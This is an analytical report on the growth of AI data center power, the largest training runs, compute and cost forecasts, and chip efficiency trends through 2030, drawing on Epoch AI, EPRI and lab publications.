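By the end of November 2026, the largest AI data center could draw more than ten times as much power as the largest training run on public record. Developers had built sites faster than several forecasts predicted, while the power record for a known run had barely risen since early 2025. A gigawatt site exists, but it is much harder to establish whether anyone has used a gigawatt to train a single model.

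### Five hundred supercomputers

*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Pilz and colleagues, has the longest record of AI hardware, covering about 500 systems that started up between 2019 and early 2025. They found candidates through automated web searches, company announcements and the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers, and checked each by hand. To be included, a system had to be on one campus, use chips suited to AI training and have at least 1% of the computing performance of the world's leading system at the time. If the owner hadn't published a power figure, they estimated one from the number and type of chips.

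Pilz and colleagues then fitted growth rates to the 57 systems that had ranked in the world's top ten when they started up. They estimated that power doubled each year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.6x to 2.2x. Their extrapolation reaches 600 MW in June 2026, 1 GW in 2027, 2 GW in 2028, 5 GW in 2029 and 9 GW in 2030. They thought a 2 GW system in 2028 was likely feasible, but expected a 9 GW system to face severe difficulties with permits and equipment.

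The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, and about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs. Its leading system for June 2024 is a Meta cluster that needed 40 MW. Epoch AI now lists Project Osmium, a Microsoft data center that OpenAI uses, as having had 95 MW of IT power a year earlier. Omitting a large site makes growth look faster than it was if the site dates from early in the period, and slower if it dates from late in the period.

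Pilz and colleagues also compared the largest company-owned systems with the largest training runs, and found that the systems consistently had about ten times the performance the runs required. Part of that gap arises because they rated each system at its fastest number format, and an H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. For example, training Grok 3 took 4×10^26 FLOP over 120 days, which at 40% of theoretical speed required hardware rated at about 1×10^20 FLOP per second. The 200,000 chips at Colossus could do four times that in 8-bit arithmetic. xAI needed only about half of the chips, which accounts for a factor of two, and 16-bit training would account for the other.

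### A record that doubles every ten months

In September 2026 Epoch AI published a newer trend for single data centers, based on the six records for IT power set since mid-2024.

| Date | Data center | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 237 MW |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 (xAI) | 278 MW |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 398 MW |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 626 MW |
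| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 910 MW |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 (xAI, now SpaceXAI) | 946 MW |

A line fitted to these points rises 2.3x per year (90% confidence interval 1.9x to 2.7x), doubling every ten months. The fit uses only six points, and half of them come from one campus. To test how much errors in the data could matter, Epoch AI randomly changed the dates and sizes 10,000 times and refitted the line each time. Most of the resulting growth rates fell between 1.5x and 2.9x per year.

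The growth rate also depends on the starting date. Growth to Colossus 2 in mid-2026 averaged 2.2x per year from Osmium's 95 MW in mid-2023, but only 1.7x from Osmium's first 48 MW at the start of 2021. Epoch AI's coverage of those earlier years is thin, but any larger 2021 site it missed would make the long-run rate even lower.

Computing capacity has grown faster than power because each generation of chips performs more computation per watt. Epoch AI calculates that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, or grown by 3.3x per year. Dividing this by the growth in power implies an efficiency gain of about 1.4x per year.

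Construction plans suggest that growth may slow. Expansions due by early 2027 roughly follow the trend, but the three record sites planned for the first half of 2028 have about half the power the trend predicts. When Epoch AI fitted a trend that allowed the growth rate to change, growth after the change was 1.5x per year. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence of a slowdown, since the dates of future sites are uncertain and all five planned records would fit the slower growth rates in its simulations.

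Growth of 2.3x per year would bring the largest site to about 18 GW of IT power at the start of 2030, while growth of 1.5x per year from the 2.3 GW planned for May 2028 would bring it to 4.4 GW. Epoch AI doesn't project either growth rate past 2028. Construction of the largest site in 2030 may not have started yet, since a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

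### From cooling fans to megawatts

Companies seldom publish the operating power of a site, so Epoch AI estimates it from visible evidence, starting with cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that almost all the electricity computers use turns into heat, and that a modern AI data center needs so much cooling equipment that most of it stands outdoors. Analysts identify the type of equipment in satellite images, count the units and measure their fans. A statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products converts those measurements into the cooling capacity of each unit. The analysts multiply that capacity by the number of units, then divide by a factor that allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, to get IT power.

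If the number and type of chips are known, Epoch AI can use a more reliable method. It multiplies the number of chips by the server power per chip, then adds its usual overhead for other IT equipment. Its default ratio of facility power to IT power is 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others.

Air quality permits provide a further check because they list the number and size of backup diesel generators and gas turbines. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI's model estimated 210.5 MW of cooling from seven towers with two fans each, almost exactly the capacity in the permit. At OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, figures from six sources for total power per building ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW.

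The method can also fail badly. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin because it had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another. It noticed the error because a building of that size could not plausibly use that much power. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, so the model doesn't work for them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyze the images, which makes that step hard for outsiders to repeat.

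Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and its dates to be within six months, each 80% of the time. It estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. It concentrates its search on the largest sites and on the United States, so if the database is missing the world's largest site, that site is more likely to be in another country.

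These estimates have been a useful check on announcements. In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that Epoch AI's satellite image showed only 350 MW of cooling. Epoch AI now estimates that 239 MW of IT power was operating in January and that the site didn't approach 1 GW until June.

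### Colossus 2 and its tenants

Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI company is now called. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), workers began clearing land beside an existing building in February 2025. By October the site had 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Their servers needed about 210 MW, or 239 MW with other IT equipment. SpaceX disclosed the chip count and server power in the filing for its stock market listing. A September satellite image had shown 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW, which agrees fairly well with the filing.

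The site's IT power reached 490 MW in April 2026 and 946 MW in June. Epoch AI put it at 1,246 MW by the end of November, with computing capacity equal to 1.48 million H100s. Including cooling, the site would draw about 1.7 GW, assuming Epoch AI's usual ratio of 1.4 between total and IT power. The 80% confidence interval for IT power is about 890 to 1,740 MW, so New Carlisle, at 1,037 MW, could be larger. The next three largest sites are OpenAI's Abilene campus at 824 MW, Meta's Prometheus at 676 MW and Microsoft's Fairwater in Atlanta at 636 MW.

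Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach 1,531 MW in February 2027, when SpaceXAI should finish a third building. The projection depends partly on mobile coolers, because the permanent equipment Epoch expects would support only about 1,390 MW.

It is unclear how much of this could train one model. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they stand close together and share an owner or operator, even if no network connects them. SpaceX's filing describes the hardware in phases, the largest of which had at least 220,000 GB300 chips and more than 400 MW of server power. If that phase were the largest group of chips that could work together, a training run at Colossus 2 could use up to about 0.65 GW, including cooling. If SpaceXAI has linked all the phases, a run could use the whole site.

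SpaceXAI also shares the site with Anthropic and Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all the capacity of the original Colossus, where xAI trained Grok 3. That capacity had grown to 340 MW of IT power. A site built for training can therefore be rented out within two years, and Anthropic may use this one for either training or inference.

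### The largest known run

Grok 4, released in July 2025, still had the largest known training run in Epoch AI's mid-2026 listing, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. *Power & grid demand*, using Epoch AI's data, ranks OpenAI's GPT-4.5 second, at about 4×10^26, and Grok 3 third. GPT-5 is fourth, with about an eighth of Grok 4's training compute.

Records of power are sparser than records of compute. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* charts the highest power estimate to date for any training run in Epoch AI's database. In August 2026 it was just over 100 MW, about twenty times the figure for GPT-3. A one-gigawatt run would therefore need almost ten times as much power as any in that record. The public data contain no run of that size, though developers could have done one without disclosing it.

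The ranking probably reflects disclosure as well as size. xAI carried out two of the three largest known training runs, yet Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that it had the least computing capacity of five leading developers at the end of 2025. The estimate for xAI is equivalent to about 615,000 H100s, compared with 1.74 million for OpenAI and 1.58 million for Google DeepMind. xAI may have devoted a larger share of its chips to training because it had fewer users to serve. But Musk has also publicized xAI's chip counts, which makes its runs easier to estimate than those of companies that don't publish such figures.

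Training runs are also harder to observe than buildings. A campus under construction is visible from space for a year or more before it opens, and its owner needs permits. But from outside, chips training a model look the same as chips answering users' questions. To estimate a run's power, a researcher needs to know how many chips the developer used, of what type and at which sites. Even a site's main user is often kept secret.

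Developers also release models well after they start training them. A developer that started a 120-day run on a site of Colossus 2's size in mid-June 2026 would have finished in mid-October. If further training and testing then took about six weeks, as they did for Grok 3, it would have released the model around the end of November. The absence of a gigawatt run from the August records is therefore weak evidence about what developers were doing in the autumn.

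The hardware would have allowed a much larger training run than Grok 4's. If training compute had kept growing 4.2x per year after July 2025, the largest model of December 2026 would have taken about 4×10^27 FLOP to train. At the efficiency Epoch AI assumed for its 10 GW distributed design, a 120-day run of that size would need about 0.7 GW. Colossus 2 and New Carlisle each have more power than that.

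### What a whole company could devote to one run

A training run can't use more power than its developer has in total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.9 GW of IT power at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.44 to 2.29 GW.

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its computing about equally between inference and R&D in 2025. Without taking chips away from its users, OpenAI could have put at most about 0.95 GW into one training run, and only by stopping all its experiments. OpenAI is therefore very unlikely to have done a gigawatt run before 2026.

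By the end of 2026 that limit should be much higher. OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as the year before. If its power capacity also triples again and is divided as before, it will have about 5.7 GW, with almost 3 GW for research and training. OpenAI would have to spread a run of that size across several sites, since Abilene has only 824 MW.

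Anthropic had less power in total but more of it at one site. At the end of 2025, the New Carlisle campus had 626 MW, almost half of the 1.4 GW that OpenAI attributed to Anthropic. Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic is the campus's only or main user. The campus has since grown to 1,037 MW of IT power, or about 1.2 GW with cooling, so Anthropic could now do a gigawatt training run there if it cleared most other work off the site.

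### Forecasts for 2026 to 2028

Several of the forecasts can now be compared with sites that exist or are under construction. The power figures in the table include cooling, using Epoch AI's standard ratios of 1.2 to 1.4.

| Forecast | What it projected | Largest single site |
|---|---|---|
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Leading system of 600 MW, June 2026 | About 1.3 GW in June 2026 |
| Aschenbrenner | Training cluster of 1 GW, 2026 | About 1.7 GW in November 2026 |
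| Epoch AI and EPRI | Training run of 0.4 to 0.7 GW, end of 2026 | About 1.7 GW in November 2026 |
| RAND | Training run of up to 1 GW in one location, 2028 | About 1.7 GW in November 2026 |
| Anthropic, July 2025 | Training run of 2 GW, 2027 | About 2.1 GW planned for February 2027 |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Training run of 5 GW, 2027 | About 2.1 GW planned for February 2027 |
| Anthropic, July 2025 | Training run of 5 GW, 2028 | 2.7 to 3.2 GW planned for May 2028 |

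Pilz and colleagues' extrapolation was too low. Colossus 2 had more than twice the power they projected for June 2026, and about 440,000 chips compared with the projected 300,000. New Carlisle passed 1 GW, including cooling, in March 2026, fifteen months earlier than they projected.

In June 2026 Colossus 2 had 1.1 million H100-equivalents and had cost an estimated $36 billion, both in line with Aschenbrenner's forecast for that year. With cooling, it needed about 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so his assumption of 1 kilowatt was close for that year. But he forecast a training cluster, and Colossus 2 would be one only if SpaceXAI can use most of it for a single model.

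The Epoch AI and EPRI curve is harder to check because it describes training runs. Starting from 80 MW, two years of growth at 2.2x to 2.9x per year gives 390 to 670 MW at the end of 2026. The largest known run used 100 to 150 MW, well below that range. Each of the five largest sites could supply more than 670 MW, including cooling, so a lack of suitable sites would not explain a shortfall. Either a developer has done a larger run that is not yet in the records, or developers have chosen to use the new capacity for something else.

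Anthropic's projection of 2 GW for 2027 looks achievable, but with little margin. Colossus 2 should have that much in February, though Anthropic is only one of its users. New Carlisle is due to reach 2.3 GW, including cooling, in March 2028, a few months too late. Anthropic could reach 2 GW sooner by combining sites. New Carlisle, Colossus 1 and Amazon's campus in Madison County, Mississippi, which Anthropic probably also uses, already have at least 2 GW between them. However, New Carlisle uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips and Colossus 1 uses Nvidia's, which would make it harder to train one model on both.

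A 5 GW run in 2027 would need more than twice the power of any single site due by then. Only SpaceX has a plan on a large enough scale. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) reports that Musk wants to add 6 to 8 GW in 2027. It forecasts that the company will grow from 2 GW at the end of 2026 to about 10 GW a year later, and its revenue estimate assumes that half of the additions, or about 4 GW, will go to SpaceX's own training.

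They base their confidence on how fast SpaceX has built. Its gas plant for Colossus 2 grew from 495 MW in February 2026 to more than 1.2 GW in July, and another building was on course to reach 450 to 500 MW about five months after its walls began to go up. But adding 8 GW in a year would be more than six times what Colossus 2 gained in its first 21 months. SpaceX would have to find land around the country with easy permits and access to gas, so a 5 GW run would have to span several new sites. Much of the power would also arrive late in 2027, so a run of 100 days or more that depended on it would not finish until 2028.

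## Will training compute keep growing four- to fivefold a year?

Most forecasts for 2030 assume that the compute used in the largest training run will keep growing about fourfold a year. No known run since July 2025 has been larger than Grok 4's, which puts the assumption in some doubt. But OpenAI has published data suggesting that the first stage of its models' training began improving much faster in early 2026.

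### The measured trend

The growth rate depends on which models and years are included. EPRI uses a rate for the ten largest models at each date, while Epoch AI's November 2026 figures cover the five largest language models.

| Models | Period | Annual growth | Multiple after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models in general | Before the early 2010s | 1.4x | 5 |
| Ten largest | Before 2018 | 6.7x | 13,500 |
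| Ten largest | Since 2018 | 4.2x | 1,300 |
| Five largest language models | Since 2020 | 5x | 3,100 |

Choosing 5x instead of 4.2x makes the largest run of 2030 about 2.4 times bigger.

The record for training compute has grown at the slower rate. GPT-4 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, and Grok 4 took about 25 times as much as GPT-4. That is a 1,750-fold increase between May 2020 and July 2025, or 4.3x per year. The trend for the top five is probably steeper because GPT-3 was far ahead of other models in 2020 and its competitors have since caught up. If no model had used more training compute than Grok 4 by the end of November 2026, the record's average growth since GPT-3 would drop to 3.2x per year.

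### Reasons to expect more growth

Training compute has kept growing through large changes in the field, with image recognition models leading the growth in the early 2010s and language models taking over around 2020. EPRI treats this stability as a reason to expect similar growth, at least in the short term. The trend is weaker evidence about 2030, because the earlier increases started from runs that were cheap for the companies paying for them.

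Developers pay for larger runs because of scaling laws, formulas fitted to past models that predict how a model's error falls as its training compute rises. A simple version is:

error = E + A / C^b

Here C is training compute, E is the error that no amount of compute can remove, and A and b are constants measured in experiments. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the error above E, so the absolute improvements get smaller. Scaling remains worthwhile only if small reductions in error keep making models more useful.

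So far investors have been willing to pay. EPRI put the cost of xAI's first Memphis cluster at $7 billion, and Colossus 2 had cost an estimated $36 billion by June 2026. The cost of the most expensive site therefore rose about fivefold in little more than a year.

Reinforcement learning gives developers another use for training compute. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and software adjusts it toward the attempts that succeeded. EPRI notes that results from this stage also improve with scale, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected it might eventually need millions of chips. Total training compute could therefore keep growing even if pretraining stalled.

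This source of growth could run out quickly, however. Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1% of pretraining compute and grows tenfold a year while pretraining stays flat. After two years, the two stages use equal compute and the total has only doubled. A third tenfold increase would make the total more than five times larger in a single year, and the developer would need enough chips to supply it. A comment on the LessWrong post *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that the recent boost to AI progress from reinforcement learning may be a one-time effect, and that Grok 4 had almost reached the point where the two stages used equal compute.

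### Cost, construction time and data

EPRI cites an estimate that the cost of training frontier models grows 2.4x per year, while Epoch AI now estimates 3.5x. At those rates, the cost of the largest cluster would rise from $7 billion in 2025 to about $560 billion or $3.7 trillion in 2030.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives three cases for the hardware cost of the largest cluster. The last column converts each cost to power, assuming $15 billion to $22 billion of hardware per gigawatt, the range in Epoch AI's 10 GW design and *Trends in AI Supercomputers*.

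| Case | What happens | Hardware cost in 2030 | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Developers finish the clusters under construction, then progress disappoints | $30 billion | 1.4 to 2 GW |
| Median | Training compute keeps growing 4.6x per year | $200 billion | 9 to 13 GW |
| Aggressive | Investors expect widespread automation soon | $1 trillion | 45 to 67 GW |

Epoch AI reduced the investment in its median and aggressive cases because all the projected runs together would have needed an unreasonable amount of power. It also expected growth in spending on the largest cluster to slow to 20 or 30% a year after 2030. Its conservative case already looks too low for spending on a single site, given the $36 billion spent on Colossus 2, although that figure may include more than hardware. The conservative case could still be right for a training run if developers use their large sites mainly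 for other work.

Construction time makes each increase in scale riskier. A gigawatt-scale site takes 2.1 years to build, and in that time compute growing 4.2x per year rises 20-fold. At the 2.6x annual growth in power that EPRI considers most likely, the site needs more than seven times the power of today's largest run. A developer must commit to it before seeing whether the models trained in the meantime justify the expense.

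Data could become scarce too. EPRI cites research finding enough text for several more years of scaling at the current pace, and video, images and audio could add to it. But *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) points out that developers train some frontier models on up to 100 times as much data as would minimize training cost for a model of that quality. They do this to get smaller models that are cheaper to run, but it uses up the supply sooner. Repeating a small, carefully selected dataset many times works less well than using a larger one of lower average quality.

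Synthetic data, which AI models generate for training other models, might make up for a shortage of human text. Patel and Han didn't test how well it works, but they had no particular reason to think it would fail. Generating it also takes computing, so the shortage could increase a developer's demand for electricity while slowing the growth of its largest training run.

### How long AI labs can outgrow the industry

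A few leading labs can increase their compute faster than the world's supply of AI chips grows if they take a larger share of it. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, Epoch AI's Josh You (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20 to 30%. With the labs inside Google and Meta, the total was probably still under half.

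These shares are uncertain because nobody knows how many chips were running. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then. About 16 million of these were running if chips take three months to install, or about 12 million if they take six. It is also unclear how Google and Meta divided their chips internally.

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI can nonetheless keep quadrupling their computing power each year for only a few years. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5x per year, down from about 6x in 2023. If the world's installed computing power also grows 2.5x per year while the three labs quadruple theirs, their combined share would rise 1.6x per year, pass half during 2027 and reach 100% between mid-2028 and mid-2029. Google, Meta and thousands of other companies need chips too, so the three labs would have to slow down well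 before then.

The largest training run could keep growing for somewhat longer. If runs lengthen by 15% a year, a cluster has to grow about 3.7x a year to keep compute on the 4.2x trend. A developer whose total computing grows only 2.5x a year could make up the difference by giving a larger share of its chips to the run. Doubling that share would keep the run on trend for a little under two years, but leave fewer chips for experiments and users.

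After that, the run could grow only as fast as the chip supply. If runs lengthened by the same 15%, training compute would grow about 2.9x per year. With the efficiency gains in EPRI's forecast, the run's power would grow about 1.8x per year, compared with EPRI's median of 2.6x.

Josh You argues that scaling can continue beyond this point only if the whole industry expands faster, which would take dramatic economic changes because capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Even the current pace would be hard to sustain. A dollar buys about 49% more chip performance each year, so increasing computing 2.5x a year requires spending on chips to rise about 1.7x a year. If all AI capital spending rose at that rate from $1 trillion in 2026, it would reach about $8 trillion in 2030, roughly a quarter of today's US economy.

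### The missing giant models of 2025

Until GPT-5, each generation of OpenAI's GPT models took roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern. Instead, OpenAI used less than it had for GPT-4.5, released six months earlier.

A shortage of chips was one reason. OpenAI had an estimated 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and a 10^27 FLOP run would have needed at least 200,000 of them, probably more, for about three months. Inference used an estimated 44% of OpenAI's computing, so the run would have taken most of what was left for experiments. Researchers use those experiments to find the best training methods before committing to a large run, which helps them avoid wasting it.

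GPT-4.5 had also disappointed many people, and Josh You told Transformer that OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. Reinforcement learning offered OpenAI comparable gains with much less compute, at least for a time. Epoch AI researchers thought reinforcement learning could keep growing at its current rate for little more than a year, after which very large pretraining runs might become attractive again.

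Transformer describes the gap as a pause. A hundredfold increase every two years would require compute to grow tenfold each year, which Josh You considers unrealistic. A hundredfold increase every three years might be feasible, since it works out to 4.6x per year, within the range of the long-run trend. On that schedule, a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute was due in early 2026.

Josh You expected no pretraining run to reach 10^27 FLOP before 2027. Growth from Grok 3's 4×10^26 FLOP in February 2025 would then be only 1.4x to 1.6x per year. That is far below the rate in the power forecasts, although total training compute could grow faster because it includes reinforcement learning.

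The chip shortage better explains the absence of a much larger training run in 2025 than in late 2026, when several sites had enough power for one. If no such run has appeared by the end of 2027, the more likely explanation will be that developers get more value from using their compute for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving paying users.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the company's pretraining progress since GPT-3.5. It measures progress by log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation. A model reads a text it hasn't seen and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The researcher takes the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the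 token that actually came next, then averages these values over the text. A lower average means better prediction.

Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the data for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose about 2% a year before February 2026 and 17% a year afterward.

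The data cover only 13 models, so the size of the change is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from four to ten times faster, depending on how METR fits the trend. Anthropic's own loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz mentions concerns that the small sample or a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens could have distorted the curve, but he doubts that its shape is an artifact.

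For power forecasts, the main gap in the data is compute, because OpenAI plotted loss against dates. Raschka wanted to see it plotted against training FLOP. The scaling law above gives a rough estimate of what compute could have contributed. If nothing else changes, the speed at which loss falls is proportional to the logarithm of compute growth. If OpenAI's pretraining compute had been growing 4.2x per year before 2026, it would have to grow 4.2^7, or about 23,000x, per year for loss to fall seven times faster. Even a fourfold acceleration would require growth of about 310x per year.

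More compute on top of a steady trend therefore can't explain the change. Either OpenAI's pretraining compute had hardly been growing, or its methods and data improved sharply, or both. Consistent with the pause of 2025, Mowshowitz sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, with the exception of the larger GPT-4.5.

The LessWrong user gw (2026) proposes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. By then it also had far more chips than its earlier runs had used. This account is speculative, but it explains both the flat years and the sudden drop. If it is right, OpenAI has been catching up with the long-run trend, and the fast improvement of 2026 is a poor guide to how fast its training runs will grow through 2030.

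Pretraining loss also doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll, broad capability indexes show no acceleration in early 2026 to match the faster fall in loss. Training compute can therefore rise while loss stays flat, and a drop in loss doesn't prove that compute rose.

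### Better algorithms and the demand for power

Better training methods let a developer reach the same result with less compute and power. EPRI cites an estimate that algorithmic advances reduce the compute needed for language models about threefold each year. DeepSeek's V3 model matched Llama 3.1 405B with about a tenth of the training compute, on hardware drawing around 3 MW. Developers with good methods may also see less need for the largest possible run. Transformer notes that Grok 4 was not clearly better than GPT-5 despite a larger pretraining run.

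But compute grew about fourfold a year while methods were improving. After DeepSeek released its efficient R1 model in January 2025, every large US cloud company announced a substantial increase in AI investment. A more efficient method lets a company train a better model on the same budget, but if its competitors have the same method, it can't stay ahead by spending less.

Some algorithmic improvements also work only, or work best, in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the hypothetical example of a technique that saves 10% at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times more efficient at 10^25 FLOP. Such techniques give developers a reason to build larger clusters.

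Patel and Han measured the gains from data and model design separately by training small models with methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. They think the design work was more valuable for keeping large runs from failing or becoming too slow, which made more compute usable. However, their experiments used at most 10^19 FLOP, and careful data selection may matter less for large models.

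The startup Magic shows both effects on a small scale. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company matched DeepSeek's V4 Pro base model with about one-fiftieth of the compute, then trained another model with ten times as much compute as its first and got better results. Magic used part of the compute it saved to scale up, but its larger run still took only about a fifth as much as DeepSeek's.

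Past training runs give little reason to think efficiency will reduce the power of the largest run while developers are competing to build the best model. They also don't establish that efficiency caused the growth, since falling chip prices and rising revenue encouraged larger runs too. Where electricity is the limit, developers can use better algorithms or better chips to get a better model from the same power.

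Efficiency would reduce power more directly if developers agreed to stop at a fixed level of capability. Pachocki published OpenAI's data partly to support such limits. Under the proposal described in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), each lab would commit not to pass a given level, defined by loss and other measurements, until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. If methods improved threefold each year, reaching the same loss would take a third as much compute as the year before. But according to Lorica, Anthropic warns that a limit on pretraining would encourage labs to get more out of reinforcement learning. The power used for a whole training run could then keep rising even while its pretraining stayed under the limit.

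## Chip efficiency and run length

Power has grown more slowly than training compute because chips have become more efficient and runs have become longer. The newest chips support the efficiency gains that EPRI assumed through 2030, if developers train with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. Further lengthening runs will probably save less power than it has so far.

### Why the published trends differ

The lowest published estimate of growth in chip efficiency from 2010 to 2023 is 26% a year, which doubles efficiency every three years. It comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), which divided the peak speed of each of 43 chips by its power rating. The study measured speed with 32-bit numbers, which most developers no longer use for training. A similar Epoch AI estimate for 2010 to 2024 is 28% a year.

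Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) instead measured leading chips by their 16-bit speed on tensor cores, circuits built for the matrix multiplications that make up most of training. An H100 is about 15 times as fast this way as with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and the 26% trend does not include that improvement.

EPRI considers the trend of 26% annual growth in chip efficiency statistically more robust, but thinks the 40% trend may better represent the chips that AI companies buy. The 40% estimate is based on only nine chips and has a confidence interval of 30 to 60%. Over five years, chips would become 3.2 times as efficient at 26% a year and 5.4 times as efficient at 40%.

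The improvement from Nvidia's H100 to its B200 fits the lower trend. The B200 performs 127% more FLOP per second for 42% more power, which EPRI calculates as a 62% gain in efficiency. The chips first shipped about two years apart, so the annual gain is 27%. (The rounded inputs give closer to 60%, or 26% a year.) Google's TPU v6 was 67% more efficient than the TPU v5e after little more than a year, which supports the higher trend, but Google designed the v6 mainly for inference.

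EPRI's low rate of 33% a year is the average of these two trends, and its high rate of 52% adds a single doubling in efficiency from a switch to 8-bit training. A doubling spread over five years is about 15% a year, which compounds with the 33% to give about 52% (1.33 × 2^(1/5) ≈ 1.52). By 2030, hardware would be about 4 times as efficient at the low rate and about 8 times at the high rate.

Both measured trends keep the number format fixed, so adding the doubling doesn't count any progress twice. The high rate also isn't unusual by past standards. Epoch AI's ten-year savings of 12-fold from hardware and 8-fold from less precise formats multiply to 96-fold, or 58% a year.

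### What the newest chips deliver

Google has published the best evidence on measured efficiency. In *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026) report that peak speed per rated watt rose 29.3-fold between 2017 and 2025. That is 52% a year, the same as EPRI's high rate. Half of the final speed comes from Ironwood's support for 8-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers throughout, the rise is about 15-fold, or 40% a year.

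TPU efficiency improved unevenly, rising only 6% between the v4 of 2021 and the v5p of 2023, then more than fivefold with Ironwood two years later. A forecast based on either step alone would have been badly wrong.

Chips in use have gained less efficiency than these peak figures suggest. Google also tracks the carbon emitted per operation, which, for a given electricity supply, depends on measured performance per watt. By that measure, Ironwood is 3.7 times as efficient as the v5p. It is about 4.1 times as efficient as the v4, a gain of 42% a year over four years. The 3.7-fold gain lies between the peak gains for 16-bit numbers (2.8-fold) and 8-bit numbers (5.6-fold), so Google may be using 8-bit arithmetic for only part of its work. Changes in utilization could also explain the difference from the peak figures.

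Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that the company's next training chip, the TPU 8t, delivers up to twice the performance per watt of its predecessor, Ironwood. He doesn't specify the number format behind that figure. He also says that a full system of 9,600 chips has nearly three times the computing performance of an Ironwood system, but that comparison appears to mix 4-bit and 8-bit figures. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* gives each TPU 8t's 4-bit speed as 12.6×10^15 FLOP per second. Multiplying that by 9,600 gives the total Vahdat reports, while Ironwood's total is for 8-bit numbers.

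The efficiency of Nvidia's newest chip, Rubin, has to be calculated from specifications. Nvidia lists the speed of a 100 MW data center with 40,000 Rubin chips, and Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 specs breakdown* puts each chip's power at about 1.8 or 2.3 kilowatts, depending on the setting. The table gives efficiency in trillions of FLOP per second per watt of chip power. It assumes that the B200, like the H100, runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers.

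| Chip | Power | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 W | 1.4 | 2.8 | Not supported |
| B200 | 1,000 W | 2.2 | 4.5 | Not compared |
| Rubin | 1,800 to 2,300 W | 1.7 to 2.2 | 7.6 to 9.7 | 15 to 19 |

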